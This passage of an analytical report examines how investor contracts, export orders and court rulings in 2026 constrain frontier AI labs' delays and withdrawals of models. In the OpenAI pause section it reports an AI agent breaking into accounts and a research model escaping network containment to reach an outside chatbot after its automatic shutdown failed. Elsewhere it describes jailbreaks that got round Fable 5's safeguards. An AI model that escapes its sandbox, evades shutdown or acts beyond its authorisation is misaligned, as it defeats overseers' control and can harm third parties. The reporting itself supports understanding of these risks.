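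Altman reportedly did not tell the nonprofit's directors about the test, although he had the opportunity. Windows Central, which summarised that report, suggested that the episode may have contributed to his dismissal in 2023. OpenAI's lead counsel rejected the allegations. The CMA found that the dismissal was unrelated to Microsoft, but both accounts could be true if the directors cared mainly about Altman's honesty with them.

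OpenAI reportedly gave Microsoft a second warning, not to rush GPT-4 into the main version of Bing. According to Business Today (2023), citing the Wall Street Journal, the chatbot behaved erratically after the February launch, and Microsoft then limited its responses. Microsoft first restricted users to five exchanges per conversation.

Microsoft's rights affected the timing and scope of GPT-4's first use. OpenAI was still preparing its own release, and without Microsoft's licence the people in India would have had to wait for that release. Microsoft probably wanted to move quickly because it was competing with Google in search. The licence let it do so, and the joint review had no known power to stop it.

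Microsoft still has a licence to OpenAI's models until 2032. Neither company mentioned the Deployment Safety Board when they published their new terms in October 2025 and April 2026, so it is unclear whether a similar test would now need joint approval.

### Who received Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Citing Fortune, anintent reported concerns that the model was "too good at hacking into software". Instead, Anthropic set up Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use the model to find and fix weaknesses in important software.

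Anthropic named eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had all invested in Anthropic or agreed to do so. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

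Security needs explain most of the list of organizations that received the model. Google and Microsoft make operating systems and browsers that billions of people use, and Amazon runs the largest cloud. All three would have been natural choices for a project to protect the world's software even if none had owned a share in Anthropic, as was the Linux Foundation, which supports the free software behind much of the internet. Anthropic also gave the model to its own competitors, which it would have had little reason to do if security were only a pretext for rewarding investors.

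Commercial ties may still have affected the choice in borderline cases. Oracle also runs a large cloud and has no known stake in Anthropic, but it was not among the eleven organisations Anthropic named. This is weak evidence, since Oracle may have been one of those it did not name.

Partners could use the model through Anthropic or through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A parity term like the one the FTC staff found would have been easy to satisfy, because no cloud had the model before the others. Access also let the three companies repair their own products before rivals without access could check theirs.

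There is no sign that investors' rights changed Anthropic's decision to hold the model back, even though a general release would have brought the cloud companies more fees. Those rights could have affected the scope of the release, because a parity term would have required Anthropic to include every cloud company that had one. But those companies would probably have qualified on security grounds anyway, so the list of partners doesn't show whether the rights had any effect.

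### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI slowed down twice in two months. In July, one of its AI agents broke into accounts during an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold.

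OpenAI had another reason for caution, because it had determined on 7 August that its upcoming Astra model might meet its Critical threshold for hacking. It wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. Monitoring the models added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run them. Still, the delay was short. By 11 September OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, and demand was so high that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

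The second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October. A research model that was supposed to have no internet access found a gap in the network's filters and used it to contact an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for more than two hours until someone stopped it. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the pause covered training, evaluations and any use of the most capable models with tools. OpenAI planned to resume after checking its fixes and running more tests, but it abandoned that model and decided to train a new one.

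During the pause, OpenAI also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI wanted to balance that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. The news came out on 28 September, a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where it would have been natural to announce a new model.

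Microsoft and Amazon both sell OpenAI's models, so both had an interest in the upgrade. None of these reports mentions an objection from either company or any effect on their products. Jain gave a safety reason for the delay, and the escape on 20 September explains the timing of the pause. Both companies could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, so the delay cost them much less than a withdrawal would have.

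The pause itself cost OpenAI little relative to its contracts. OpenAI promised to spend $138 billion with Amazon over eight years, an average of about $47 million a day. Leaving all of that capacity idle for 11 days would have wasted about $520 million. The actual cost was probably much lower, because spending under such contracts usually starts low and grows, and the pause covered only OpenAI's strongest models. OpenAI could also have used spare chips to serve the customers it had been turning away, which would have raised the revenue it shares with Microsoft.

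OpenAI has since made its procedures more formal. On 28 September, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that labs should have to document their safety reasoning before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Under the November rules in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a model needs one review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before release. OpenAI also monitors most internal and external uses of its models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The reviews give OpenAI more chances to stop a model before a partner receives it.

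### Competitors or investors?

In two explanations of why it will not slow down alone, Anthropic cites competitors and does not mention investors. The company argues in its Responsible Scaling Policy that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told TIME that it made little sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

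Anthropic took the same position when it sold shares to the public. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company warned buyers its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz thought Anthropic would take only one step without its rivals, which was to accept outside evaluators inside the company. He also thought it had played down to investors how much it would pay for safety.

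According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI made a similar argument, saying that its pause hurt its competitive position and that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground. At a staff meeting in September, Altman had already raised the idea of a pause coordinated with rival labs, Siddiqui reported. Such coordination has its own legal risk. TechSpot reported that Altman's support for Anthropic's call to slow down had helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

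Public statements can't rule out pressure from investors, since no lab would gain much by admitting to it. But pressure from cloud contracts would work differently from pressure from competitors. If every lab paused together, Anthropic's customers would have nowhere better to go and many would wait, but Anthropic would still owe its cloud suppliers minimum payments. If Anthropic paused alone without those contracts, it would save money on computing but lose customers to its rivals. In the earlier example of a three-month withdrawal, take-or-pay contracts accounted for about half of the $6.8 billion cost, and lost sales for the rest.

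Some investors also have less to fear from one lab's pause than the lab does. Amazon owns about 5% of OpenAI and 14.6% of Anthropic, and it sells both companies' models. If OpenAI paused and its customers switched to Claude, Amazon would lose on its OpenAI stake but gain on its Anthropic stake, whereas it would lose on both if both labs paused. Amazon therefore has more reason to resist an industry-wide slowdown, the kind Anthropic says it wants, than a pause by a single lab.

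### The clauses that would settle it

None of the 2026 cases shows what would happen if a lab broke a firm promise to an investor, because no such promise is public. Knowing six kinds of contract term would answer most of the question of whether a lab can delay or withhold a model that its investors expect.

| Term | What it would settle | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery date | Whether waiting breaks a promise | OpenAI and Amazon forecast when they would launch their joint product, but their contract is secret |
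| Parity or first-release term | Whether a lab can start with a small release elsewhere | OpenAI must ship first on Azure; the FTC staff did not name the lab bound by a parity term |
| Safety carve-out | Whether the lab owes damages for waiting | None, apart from the "appropriate safety guardrails" on Microsoft's access to post-AGI models |
| Suspension right | Whether the lab can switch off a model that a partner is selling | None |
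| Transfer of weights | Whether the partner could run the model without the lab's help | Microsoft's licence lasts until 2032, but the rules for handing over models are secret |
| Exit terms | How much a long pause would cost | Mostly public for Anthropic, with no safety problem among the grounds for leaving |

A partner's filings do not always fill these gaps. Anthropic's deal with CoreWeave, a cloud company, was reportedly worth $6.8 billion, but Cape Fear Advisors did not find the deal in any of CoreWeave's securities filings.

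A safety carve-out is a clause that excuses a lab from a promise, or gives it more time, when the lab has a safety reason to wait. Commercial contracts often excuse delays that a government orders, but OpenAI and Anthropic made their 2026 decisions themselves. A carve-out for such decisions needs to specify what triggers it, and the obvious choice is the lab's own safety framework.

A contractual exemption for safety delays could fail in practice. Suppose Anthropic promised Google a model by 1 June, and the contract excused any delay that the Responsible Scaling Policy required. In May, testers find that the model can break into hospital networks. The policy has no threshold for hacking, so it doesn't require a delay and the contract doesn't excuse one. Anthropic could still hold the model back, as it did with Mythos Preview, but it might owe Google damages.

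Under the same clause, the contract would excuse a delay that the policy required because the model was highly capable and Anthropic had a clear lead. If a rival then caught up, Anthropic's duty to wait could end, and Google could demand the model immediately. It may be reasonable for a policy to make the delay depend on competitors, but that is a poor condition for deciding when a contract requires delivery.

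A broader clause could let Anthropic delay a release whenever its Responsible Scaling Officer decided in good faith that it was unsafe. Google would worry that Anthropic might use the clause to favour its own service. The contract could address this by allowing the delay only if Anthropic also withheld the model from its own customers, except for security testing.

A suspension right would have to cover models that the partner already runs. Anthropic can switch off a model on its own service within minutes, but on a partner's cloud it may need the partner to act. The contract would have to set a deadline for the partner, perhaps 24 hours, and specify who compensates customers who relied on the model.

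## What happens to investor rights when a government restricts access?

A lab doesn't have to supply a model to its investor while the law forbids it, so a government order can override a delivery promise or a parity term. The lab usually still has to pay that investor for computing capacity, because an order against a model doesn't make the payments illegal.

Anthropic had two disputes with the US government in 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred it from giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, and Anthropic and its cloud partners switched the models off for everyone for 18 days. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had reported the flaw that led to the order. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop two limits on how the military could use Claude. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all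 sell cloud services to the Pentagon, so that dispute also threatened their business with Anthropic.

### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, which has classifiers (smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work.

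A source at Anthropic told Axios that officials phoned the company at about 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

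Export controls require a company to get a licence before it sends certain goods or technology abroad. Under the "deemed export" rule, sharing the technology with a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export. Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a particular company that it needs a licence. According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), this use of one was unprecedented. The order covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

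US citizens could legally have kept using the models, but Anthropic suspended access for all users because it had no reliable way to check their nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks and reported that all of them, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government had overreacted. She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions that people defending software normally ask.

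The flaw may not have been the only reason. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Semafor report in which unnamed sources said the government suspected that a Chinese-linked group had already used the technique. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this with it. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency had wanted emergency controls even before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had given officials a list of 111 organisations that would get access to the earlier Mythos model, and then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China.

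David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration issued the order only after Dario Amodei refused its request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Other agencies did not formally review the decision. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that no such review was required.

### Did Amazon cause the order?

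Amazon's report triggered the order, but it is less clear whether Amazon wanted one. According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon's researchers promptly told Anthropic about the flaw. On 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, described the flaw to Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary.

Accounts of how that call came about conflict:

- Two people familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy mentioned the flaw during a call with White House officials about something else, and that they urged him to tell Bessent. He reportedly also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading lab's models.
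- Politico's unnamed source said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on Fable 5.
- Axios reported that Amazon called officials to share its report, and that at least five other companies also contacted the administration. It did not name them, so other investors in Anthropic may have been among them.

Amazon said only that governments often ask it about security risks and that it doesn't discuss the details.

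Amazon did not need any investor right to do this, because Fable 5 was on general sale and any company could have tested it and called Washington. But officials evidently took Amazon seriously. Sacks described the source of the report as a highly credible partner of both Anthropic and the government, which an unknown security researcher would hardly be.

Some people suspected Amazon's motives because it competes with Anthropic, and one Amazon engineer told Fortune that colleagues were joking that the company had "snitched". But sabotage seems unlikely, because Amazon sold Fable 5 itself and had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. More plausibly, Amazon did not want to be caught hiding a security flaw, since its cloud serves many government customers.

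In this case an investor's influence led to a stricter outcome than the lab wanted. A lab could contractually require its partners to give it time to fix a flaw before they report it, as security researchers often agree to do. Such a term would probably need an exception for talking to the government, which would have covered Jassy's call.

### How the clouds switched the models off

Amazon told customers on its status page that Anthropic had "asked us to revoke access" for all users in all regions, according to the copy of the page in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 across its coding assistant, Copilot, the same day. Google had listed the model on 9 June, and Google Cloud told developers at the end of June that Fable 5 would "be returning soon".

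A lab can get a model off its investors' clouds within hours when the law requires it, but this is only weak evidence that it could do so as quickly by choice. Amazon would have taken a legal risk by continuing to serve Fable 5, and it had reported the flaw itself. Amazon might have been slower if Anthropic had found a danger that Amazon thought minor.

Anthropic's control also depends on who runs the service. Amazon offered Fable 5 through Bedrock, which Amazon manages, and through Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates (AWS, 2026). Anthropic presumably needed Amazon's help only for Bedrock. On Microsoft's Foundry, Anthropic handles customers' data and provides the service-level agreement, a promise about how reliably the service will work (Virtualization Review, 2026). A Foundry customer who wanted compensation for an outage would therefore probably have to ask Anthropic rather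 than Microsoft.

Anthropic had also attached a safety condition to a partner's product. It keeps Fable 5 users' prompts and the model's answers for up to 30 days to detect misuse. Copilot customers on business plans had to accept this before they could turn the model on, although other Claude models in Copilot kept no data.

The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of named "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 without a licence, Tech Policy Press reported. An investor not on that list would still have had to wait, even if it had a contractual right to early access.

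Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services the next day and promised to restore it on cloud platforms "as quickly as possible". Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reports that the model was working there on 1 July. A parity term would therefore have caused little trouble with Amazon.

### What Anthropic agreed to

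In his letter withdrawing the controls, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had promised to look for and fix security risks in the models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for Mythos, Fable and future models. Reuters saw the letter, and The Jerusalem Post published it in *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*.

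Anthropic said it had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless coding requests. It promised to give government testers early access to a model and its safeguards before broadly releasing any model that advances national-security capabilities. It also promised staff and computing power for joint research.

These commitments add a step between finishing a model and delivering it to an investor. Suppose Anthropic had promised a cloud company a model by 1 September, and government testers asked on 25 August for three more weeks. Anthropic calls its proposed industry standard voluntary, so it might have no legal excuse for delivering late. Future contracts could solve this by starting the delivery period when government testing ends.

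Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Jailbreaks are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. Under the proposal, a jailbreak scores higher if it gives attackers abilities they could not get elsewhere, works for many tasks, takes little effort to turn into an attack, and is easy to find.

Anthropic proposes to use the scale to decide how to respond to new jailbreaks, so three companies that invest in Anthropic, sell its models and compete with it will help decide how serious a flaw must be to warrant a response. They know a lot about security and have good reason to want a workable standard. Each also profits from selling Claude but might gain if Claude, a rival to its own models, were withdrawn, so it is hard to guess which way they would lean.

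### Why the Pentagon called Anthropic a supply-chain risk

The Pentagon began using Claude in 2024. By early 2026 it wanted a contract that would let it use the models for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic insisted on barring the use of Claude to control lethal autonomous weapons or carry out mass surveillance of Americans.

On 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the contractor ban as covering business "even if unrelated to the military".

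Read literally, this would have barred Amazon, Google and Microsoft from hosting Claude, selling it or renting computers to Anthropic if they wanted to keep their military contracts. Herrera and Nolan describe the formal designation as having a narrower effect, keeping Claude out of the military and out of contractors' work for the Pentagon. That would have left the three companies' other business with Anthropic unaffected.

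All three companies acted as if the narrow version applied. Between March and May, Google and Amazon went ahead with new investment and computing deals with Anthropic, and in June all three were selling Claude to ordinary customers. A federal judge in California had paused the government's measures there on 26 March, which must have made this easier.

The investors' position could have been much worse if the broad ban had survived. Amazon might have argued that it could no longer supply Anthropic, and Anthropic would have lost computing power it had planned to use for years. A government can therefore pressure a lab through its suppliers without giving the lab any orders.

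### Why two courts reached different answers

The Pentagon relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. One is a military procurement law, and challenges to it can go to an ordinary federal court. The other is a 2018 supply-chain security law covering government purchases. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company has 60 days to challenge an exclusion under that law in the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic filed there on 9 March.

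| | California court | Washington appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| First ruling | Blocked the designation on 26 March | Refused to suspend the designation on 8 April |
| Main ruling | Against the government, in August | For the government, 2–1, on 25 September |
| What followed | The government had already appealed the March ruling | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October |

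In California, Judge Rita Lin focused on the government's motives. In the spring she called its conduct "Orwellian" and found that the Pentagon's own records tied the designation to Anthropic's "hostile manner through the press", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. By August the government had submitted the documents meant to justify its actions. The court called them "slim" and held that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

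The judges in Washington were more concerned with who should decide what the military buys. When they refused in April to suspend the designation, they were reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict". At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said that a model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

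In his majority opinion in September, Katsas held that weighing the risks of new technology was the defence secretary's job, according to Krumins's summary in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority also accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's influence over its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). A developer decides what its model refuses to do, issues updates and can sometimes cut off access. The Pentagon feared that Anthropic might use that influence to limit a military operation it objected to. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply-chain risk.

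The ruling still stood in mid-November, and no decision on the rehearing had been reported by early December 2026. The Pentagon could therefore still exclude Anthropic under one law, although the California court had ruled against the Pentagon under the other.

The majority's reasoning creates a problem for labs that want to keep control of models on a partner's cloud. If a contract lets a lab switch off a dangerous model within 24 hours wherever it runs, a safety team would see that as protection, but a military customer could see it as a way for the lab to disable its software during a war. The government itself benefited from this kind of control in June, because its order would have achieved little if Anthropic could not have removed Fable 5 from other companies' clouds.

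A lab could reassure the Pentagon by handing over a model's weights and giving up the ability to change or withdraw it, or by letting a trusted cloud company run the model for military customers. Either choice weakens the lab's control over its technology, and the second strengthens an investor's position. The ruling doesn't force any lab to do either, because it concerns only what the government may refuse to buy.

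### Who pays when supply becomes illegal?

Contract law normally excuses a company from doing something that the government has made illegal. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of US law that judges often follow, sets two main conditions. The two sides must have signed on the assumption that no such order would come, and the company must not have caused the order through its own fault. If the order is temporary, the company's duty normally resumes when it ends.

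The first condition will be harder to meet in contracts signed from now on, because the government has recalled a commercial AI model. A lab that signed in 2025 could say that nobody expected a recall.

Companies therefore write their own rules into their contracts. A *force majeure* clause lists events outside either side's control, such as wars, floods and government orders, that excuse a failure to perform. It often doesn't cover payments, so a customer who owes money still has to pay. A *change-of-law* clause covers new legal rules that make a contract illegal or more expensive. It may require the two sides to renegotiate, or it may set in advance who pays the extra cost.

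No cloud company is known to have claimed damages over the June suspension. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, and customers could switch to Claude Opus 4.8. A longer ban on a more established model would lead to several disputes.

The timing of a withdrawal could affect investors' rights. Officials made their demand by telephone at 1 p.m., and the legal order came more than four hours later. If Anthropic had withdrawn the models at 2 p.m., a cloud company could have argued that the withdrawal was voluntary. OpenAI was in a similar position when it limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. A clause that covers official requests as well as orders would better protect a lab.

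A cloud company could also point out that the order barred only foreign nationals, and might argue that Anthropic could lawfully have kept serving a customer whose staff were all US citizens. Anthropic would reply that nobody could verify the staff's citizenship within a few hours. That reply is convincing for an 18-day ban but less so for a six-month one, which would give the companies time to build a system for checking nationality.

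Sacks's account raises the question of whether Anthropic was at fault. If Anthropic could have avoided the order by fixing the flaw or pausing Fable 5, a partner might say that it brought the order on itself. Anthropic could answer that it was given almost no time and that the flaw was minor.

The order may have been unlawful. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Fortune it was on "very shaky legal ground", and an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog questioned whether giving someone access to a model counts as releasing its technology. Anthropic could probably have relied on the order anyway. Under the Restatement's commentary, an order doesn't have to be valid, but a company is expected to try in good faith to avoid it. Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend to negotiate.

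The June order did not stop Anthropic from paying its investors for computers or using those computers for other models.

| Promise | Likely effect of an export order | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| The lab supplies a model to a cloud company | Paused | The lab loses sales, and the cloud company loses fees |
| The cloud company provides the model to a customer | Paused, if the contract covers government orders | The customer, apart from any credits it is owed |
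| The lab pays for computing capacity | None | The lab |
| An investor releases money when the lab reaches a revenue target | None, unless the contract adjusts the target | The lab, if lost sales make it miss the target |

If Anthropic's minimum payments to Google and Amazon were spread evenly over their contracts, 18 days of payments would total about $1.4 billion. Anthropic wasted little of that in June because it still had other models to run on the same chips.

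A long ban would cost much more. Suppose a lab pays $1 billion a month for capacity, and a banned model used a third of it. If the ban lasts six months and the lab has no other use for the chips, it pays $2 billion for capacity it doesn't use. A change-of-law clause could reduce the minimum payment by a third during the ban. The cloud company would then lose the $2 billion, unless it could rent the chips to someone else. Splitting the loss would cost each side $1 billion and give both a reason to find another use for the chips.

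Anthropic's agreements with Google and Amazon allow some adjustments and exceptions to the minimums, but outsiders can't tell whether a government order would qualify for one. If it doesn't, Anthropic would have to pay for all the capacity it couldn't use during a ban.

### What a Gulf investor can ask for

A foreign investor may need the US government's approval for rights that Amazon or Microsoft can negotiate without it. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments led by the Treasury, reviews foreign purchases for national-security risks. It looked only at deals that gave a foreigner control of a US business until a 2018 law extended its reach to some minority stakes in companies that work with critical technology or infrastructure, or that hold sensitive personal data. These companies probably include frontier labs.

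A minority stake in such a company falls under the committee's rules, whatever its size, if the investor also gets any of the following:

- access to important technical information that is not public;
- a board seat, the right to nominate a director, or a board observer;
- a part in important decisions about the technology, other than by voting its shares.

Ordinary financial reports don't count as technical information. Certain investors from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom are exempt from the minority-stake rules, but investors from the Gulf states are not.

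At various times, Microsoft has had a board observer at OpenAI, employees working inside the company and a say in major decisions. An overseas fund with any of these rights could have faced a foreign-investment review, but Microsoft did not, because it is American.

The Qatar Investment Authority, a state investment fund, took part in Anthropic's $13 billion funding round in September 2025. Anthropic did not announce any board or information rights for the fund. If the fund received only shares and financial reports, the rules probably didn't cover its stake. If it also received a board observer, the committee could have reviewed the deal even if the stake was less than 1% of Anthropic. Filings with the committee are confidential, so outsiders don't know whether it looked at the investment.

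The committee can approve the investment with conditions. For example, it could let the Qatari fund have an observer who leaves the room when directors discuss unreleased models, or require that the fund receive no technical information. If no condition would be enough, the committee can ask the president to block the deal.

Export controls could add another obstacle. If the Qatari fund's engineers had been helping Anthropic build a model in June, the order would have barred them from using Fable 5, as it barred Anthropic's own foreign staff. The essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog noted that the Commerce Department could also have put the models on its general list of controlled technology. Foreign investors who wanted technical access or an observer might then have had to notify CFIUS before closing a deal.

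The rules therefore push foreign funds towards passive shareholdings and away from co-development, but they don't remove every kind of influence. In a memo to staff that Wired published in July 2025, Amodei explained why Anthropic would seek money from the Gulf, and worried that investors could gain some soft power from the prospect of investing again in later rounds. A passive investor could have this influence without an observer seat or technical briefings, and so without triggering a review.

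## What happened when companies in other industries sold such rights?

Companies short of money have usually given up more control than richer ones, and some renegotiated once they had other sources of funding. The best evidence comes from biotechnology, where small firms have long paid for research through alliances with large drug companies. In 200 alliances signed between 1980 and 1995, poorer firms gave their partners more control. Alliances signed when stock market investors were avoiding biotechnology did worse than others.

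Three cases show what particular contract terms can do. Genentech ran its own research for 19 years under a majority owner, Roche, before Roche bought the rest of the company. ASML accepted investment from three rival customers in 2012 without giving any of them an exclusive product. Argo AI, which developed self-driving cars, closed in 2022 when Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding it.

| | Roche and Genentech | ASML and its customers | Ford, Volkswagen and Argo AI |
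|---|---|---|---|
| Investors' stake | 60% in 1990 | 23%, split between three rivals | Most of the company |
| Votes | A majority | None on ordinary matters | A majority |
| Key term | Roche had to pay a fair price for a full buyout | Every chipmaker could use the results | No lasting promise of money |
| Outcome | Full buyout in 2009 | ASML stayed independent | Closed in 2022 |

### Why an inventor without cash gives up too much

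*The Management of Innovation* (Aghion and Tirole, 1994) examines who should own an invention when a research firm does the work and a customer pays for it. In its model, the contract is incomplete because nobody can describe in advance what the researchers will discover or prove in court how hard they tried. Ownership therefore has to provide the incentive. If the research firm owns the invention, it earns part of the value because the customer must bargain for a licence. The researchers have less to gain from working harder if the customer owns it.

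The customer may also contribute equipment or expertise, and it has more reason to do so if it owns the result. Ownership should therefore go to the side whose effort adds more value.

Suppose a successful drug would be worth $100 million. It has a 40% chance of success if the researchers do the minimum, and 70% if they make an extra effort that costs them the equivalent of $14 million. If the research firm owns the drug, it splits the value equally with the drug company, so the extra effort raises the researchers' expected income by $15 million and is just worth making. If the drug company owns the drug, the researchers do only the minimum.

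| | Research firm owns the drug | Drug company owns the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 70% | 40% |
| Drug company's expected gain | $35 million | $40 million |
| Research firm's expected gain, after its effort | $21 million | $0 |
| **Total** | **$56 million** | **$40 million** |

The two sides together gain $16 million more if the research firm owns the drug, but the drug company is $5 million worse off. A research firm with savings could pay the drug company $10 million for ownership, leaving both better off. A firm without savings can't, so the drug company keeps the drug and the extra value is lost. Offering the drug company a larger share of later proceeds wouldn't solve this, because the researchers need at least 47% to justify the effort. That would leave the drug company with an expected $37 million, less than the $40 million it expects from owning the drug.

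This problem arises only if the drug company has the stronger bargaining position. It gets worse when small firms can't raise money elsewhere, since leaving control with them may then be "desirable but not feasible" (Lerner and Tsai, 2000, *Do Equity Financing Cycles Matter?*). Under this theory, it might be efficient for an AI lab to share some rights to a frontier model with a cloud company, because the cloud company's computers contribute a lot to it.

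### Counting control in 200 drug alliances

Lerner and Merges (1998), in *The Control of Technology Alliances*, tested the prediction on 200 alliances, most of them between a biotechnology firm and a drug company. They counted how many of 25 control rights in each went to the company that provided the money. These rights included managing clinical trials, making the drug, owning patents, delaying publications and sitting on the research firm's board.

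Richer research firms gave up fewer rights. In one of the regressions, a firm with almost no shareholders' equity gave up about ten of the 25 rights, and each additional $100 million of equity reduced that by about one. Sytch and Bubenzer (2008), in *Research on Strategic Alliances in Biotechnology*, describe the same effect as an 11% drop in the partner's rights for a one standard deviation increase in equity. But the regressions explained only about 5% of the variation in rights between alliances.

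Two results fit the theory badly. Partners got more rights in early-stage projects, when the researchers' effort is hardest to specify and, under the theory, the researchers would usually be in charge. Among poor firms, those with more patents gave up more control, although patents should have made them more attractive partners. Among richer firms, those with more patents gave up less control. Lerner and Merges questioned whether the alliances were designed to create as much joint value as possible.

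Counting rights is also a crude measure, because control of clinical trials counts the same as a right to buy more shares. Firms also differ in which rights they value. Haeussler and Higgins (2012), in *Explaining Preferences for Control Rights in Strategic Alliances*, surveyed biotechnology firms and found that their capabilities strongly predicted which rights they wanted. A firm that has never run a large trial may lose little by letting its partner run one.

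The case studies by Lerner and Merges show how much a firm's bank balance could matter. When ALZA, a drug-delivery company, signed with the Swiss company Ciba-Geigy in January 1978, ALZA had little more than $1 million in the bank and was spending $2 million a month more than it earned. Ciba-Geigy received eight of the eleven board seats, 80% of the votes, the right to make any of ALZA's current or future products, and a veto over ALZA's other alliances.

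Even this much formal control did not work well. ALZA's researchers went around Ciba-Geigy's middle managers or ignored their instructions, and in November 1981 Ciba-Geigy agreed to end the alliance and sell its shares back.

ImmuLogic, which worked on allergy drugs, avoided ALZA's position by raising money first. It feared that a drug company would draw out negotiations until ImmuLogic had almost run out of cash, so it sold shares to the public in May 1991 and signed an alliance in December, keeping an equal role in planning US marketing. Anthropic, by contrast, signed its largest computing contracts before its stock market listing.

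In 1992, Repligen and Eli Lilly divided control by expertise. Repligen led the development of their main heart drug and would manufacture it unless severe difficulties arose with regulators, while Lilly controlled marketing. In return for the manufacturing rights, Repligen accepted a lower royalty than first planned, 5% of the sales price, though it would also supply the drug to Lilly at a profit. An AI lab could bargain similarly, for instance by accepting a smaller share of revenue in return for the final say on safety tests.

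Control rights did not keep Lilly in the project, however. It extended the project in June 1995 but cancelled its involvement three months later, citing changed internal priorities.

### Did alliances signed in bad times do worse?

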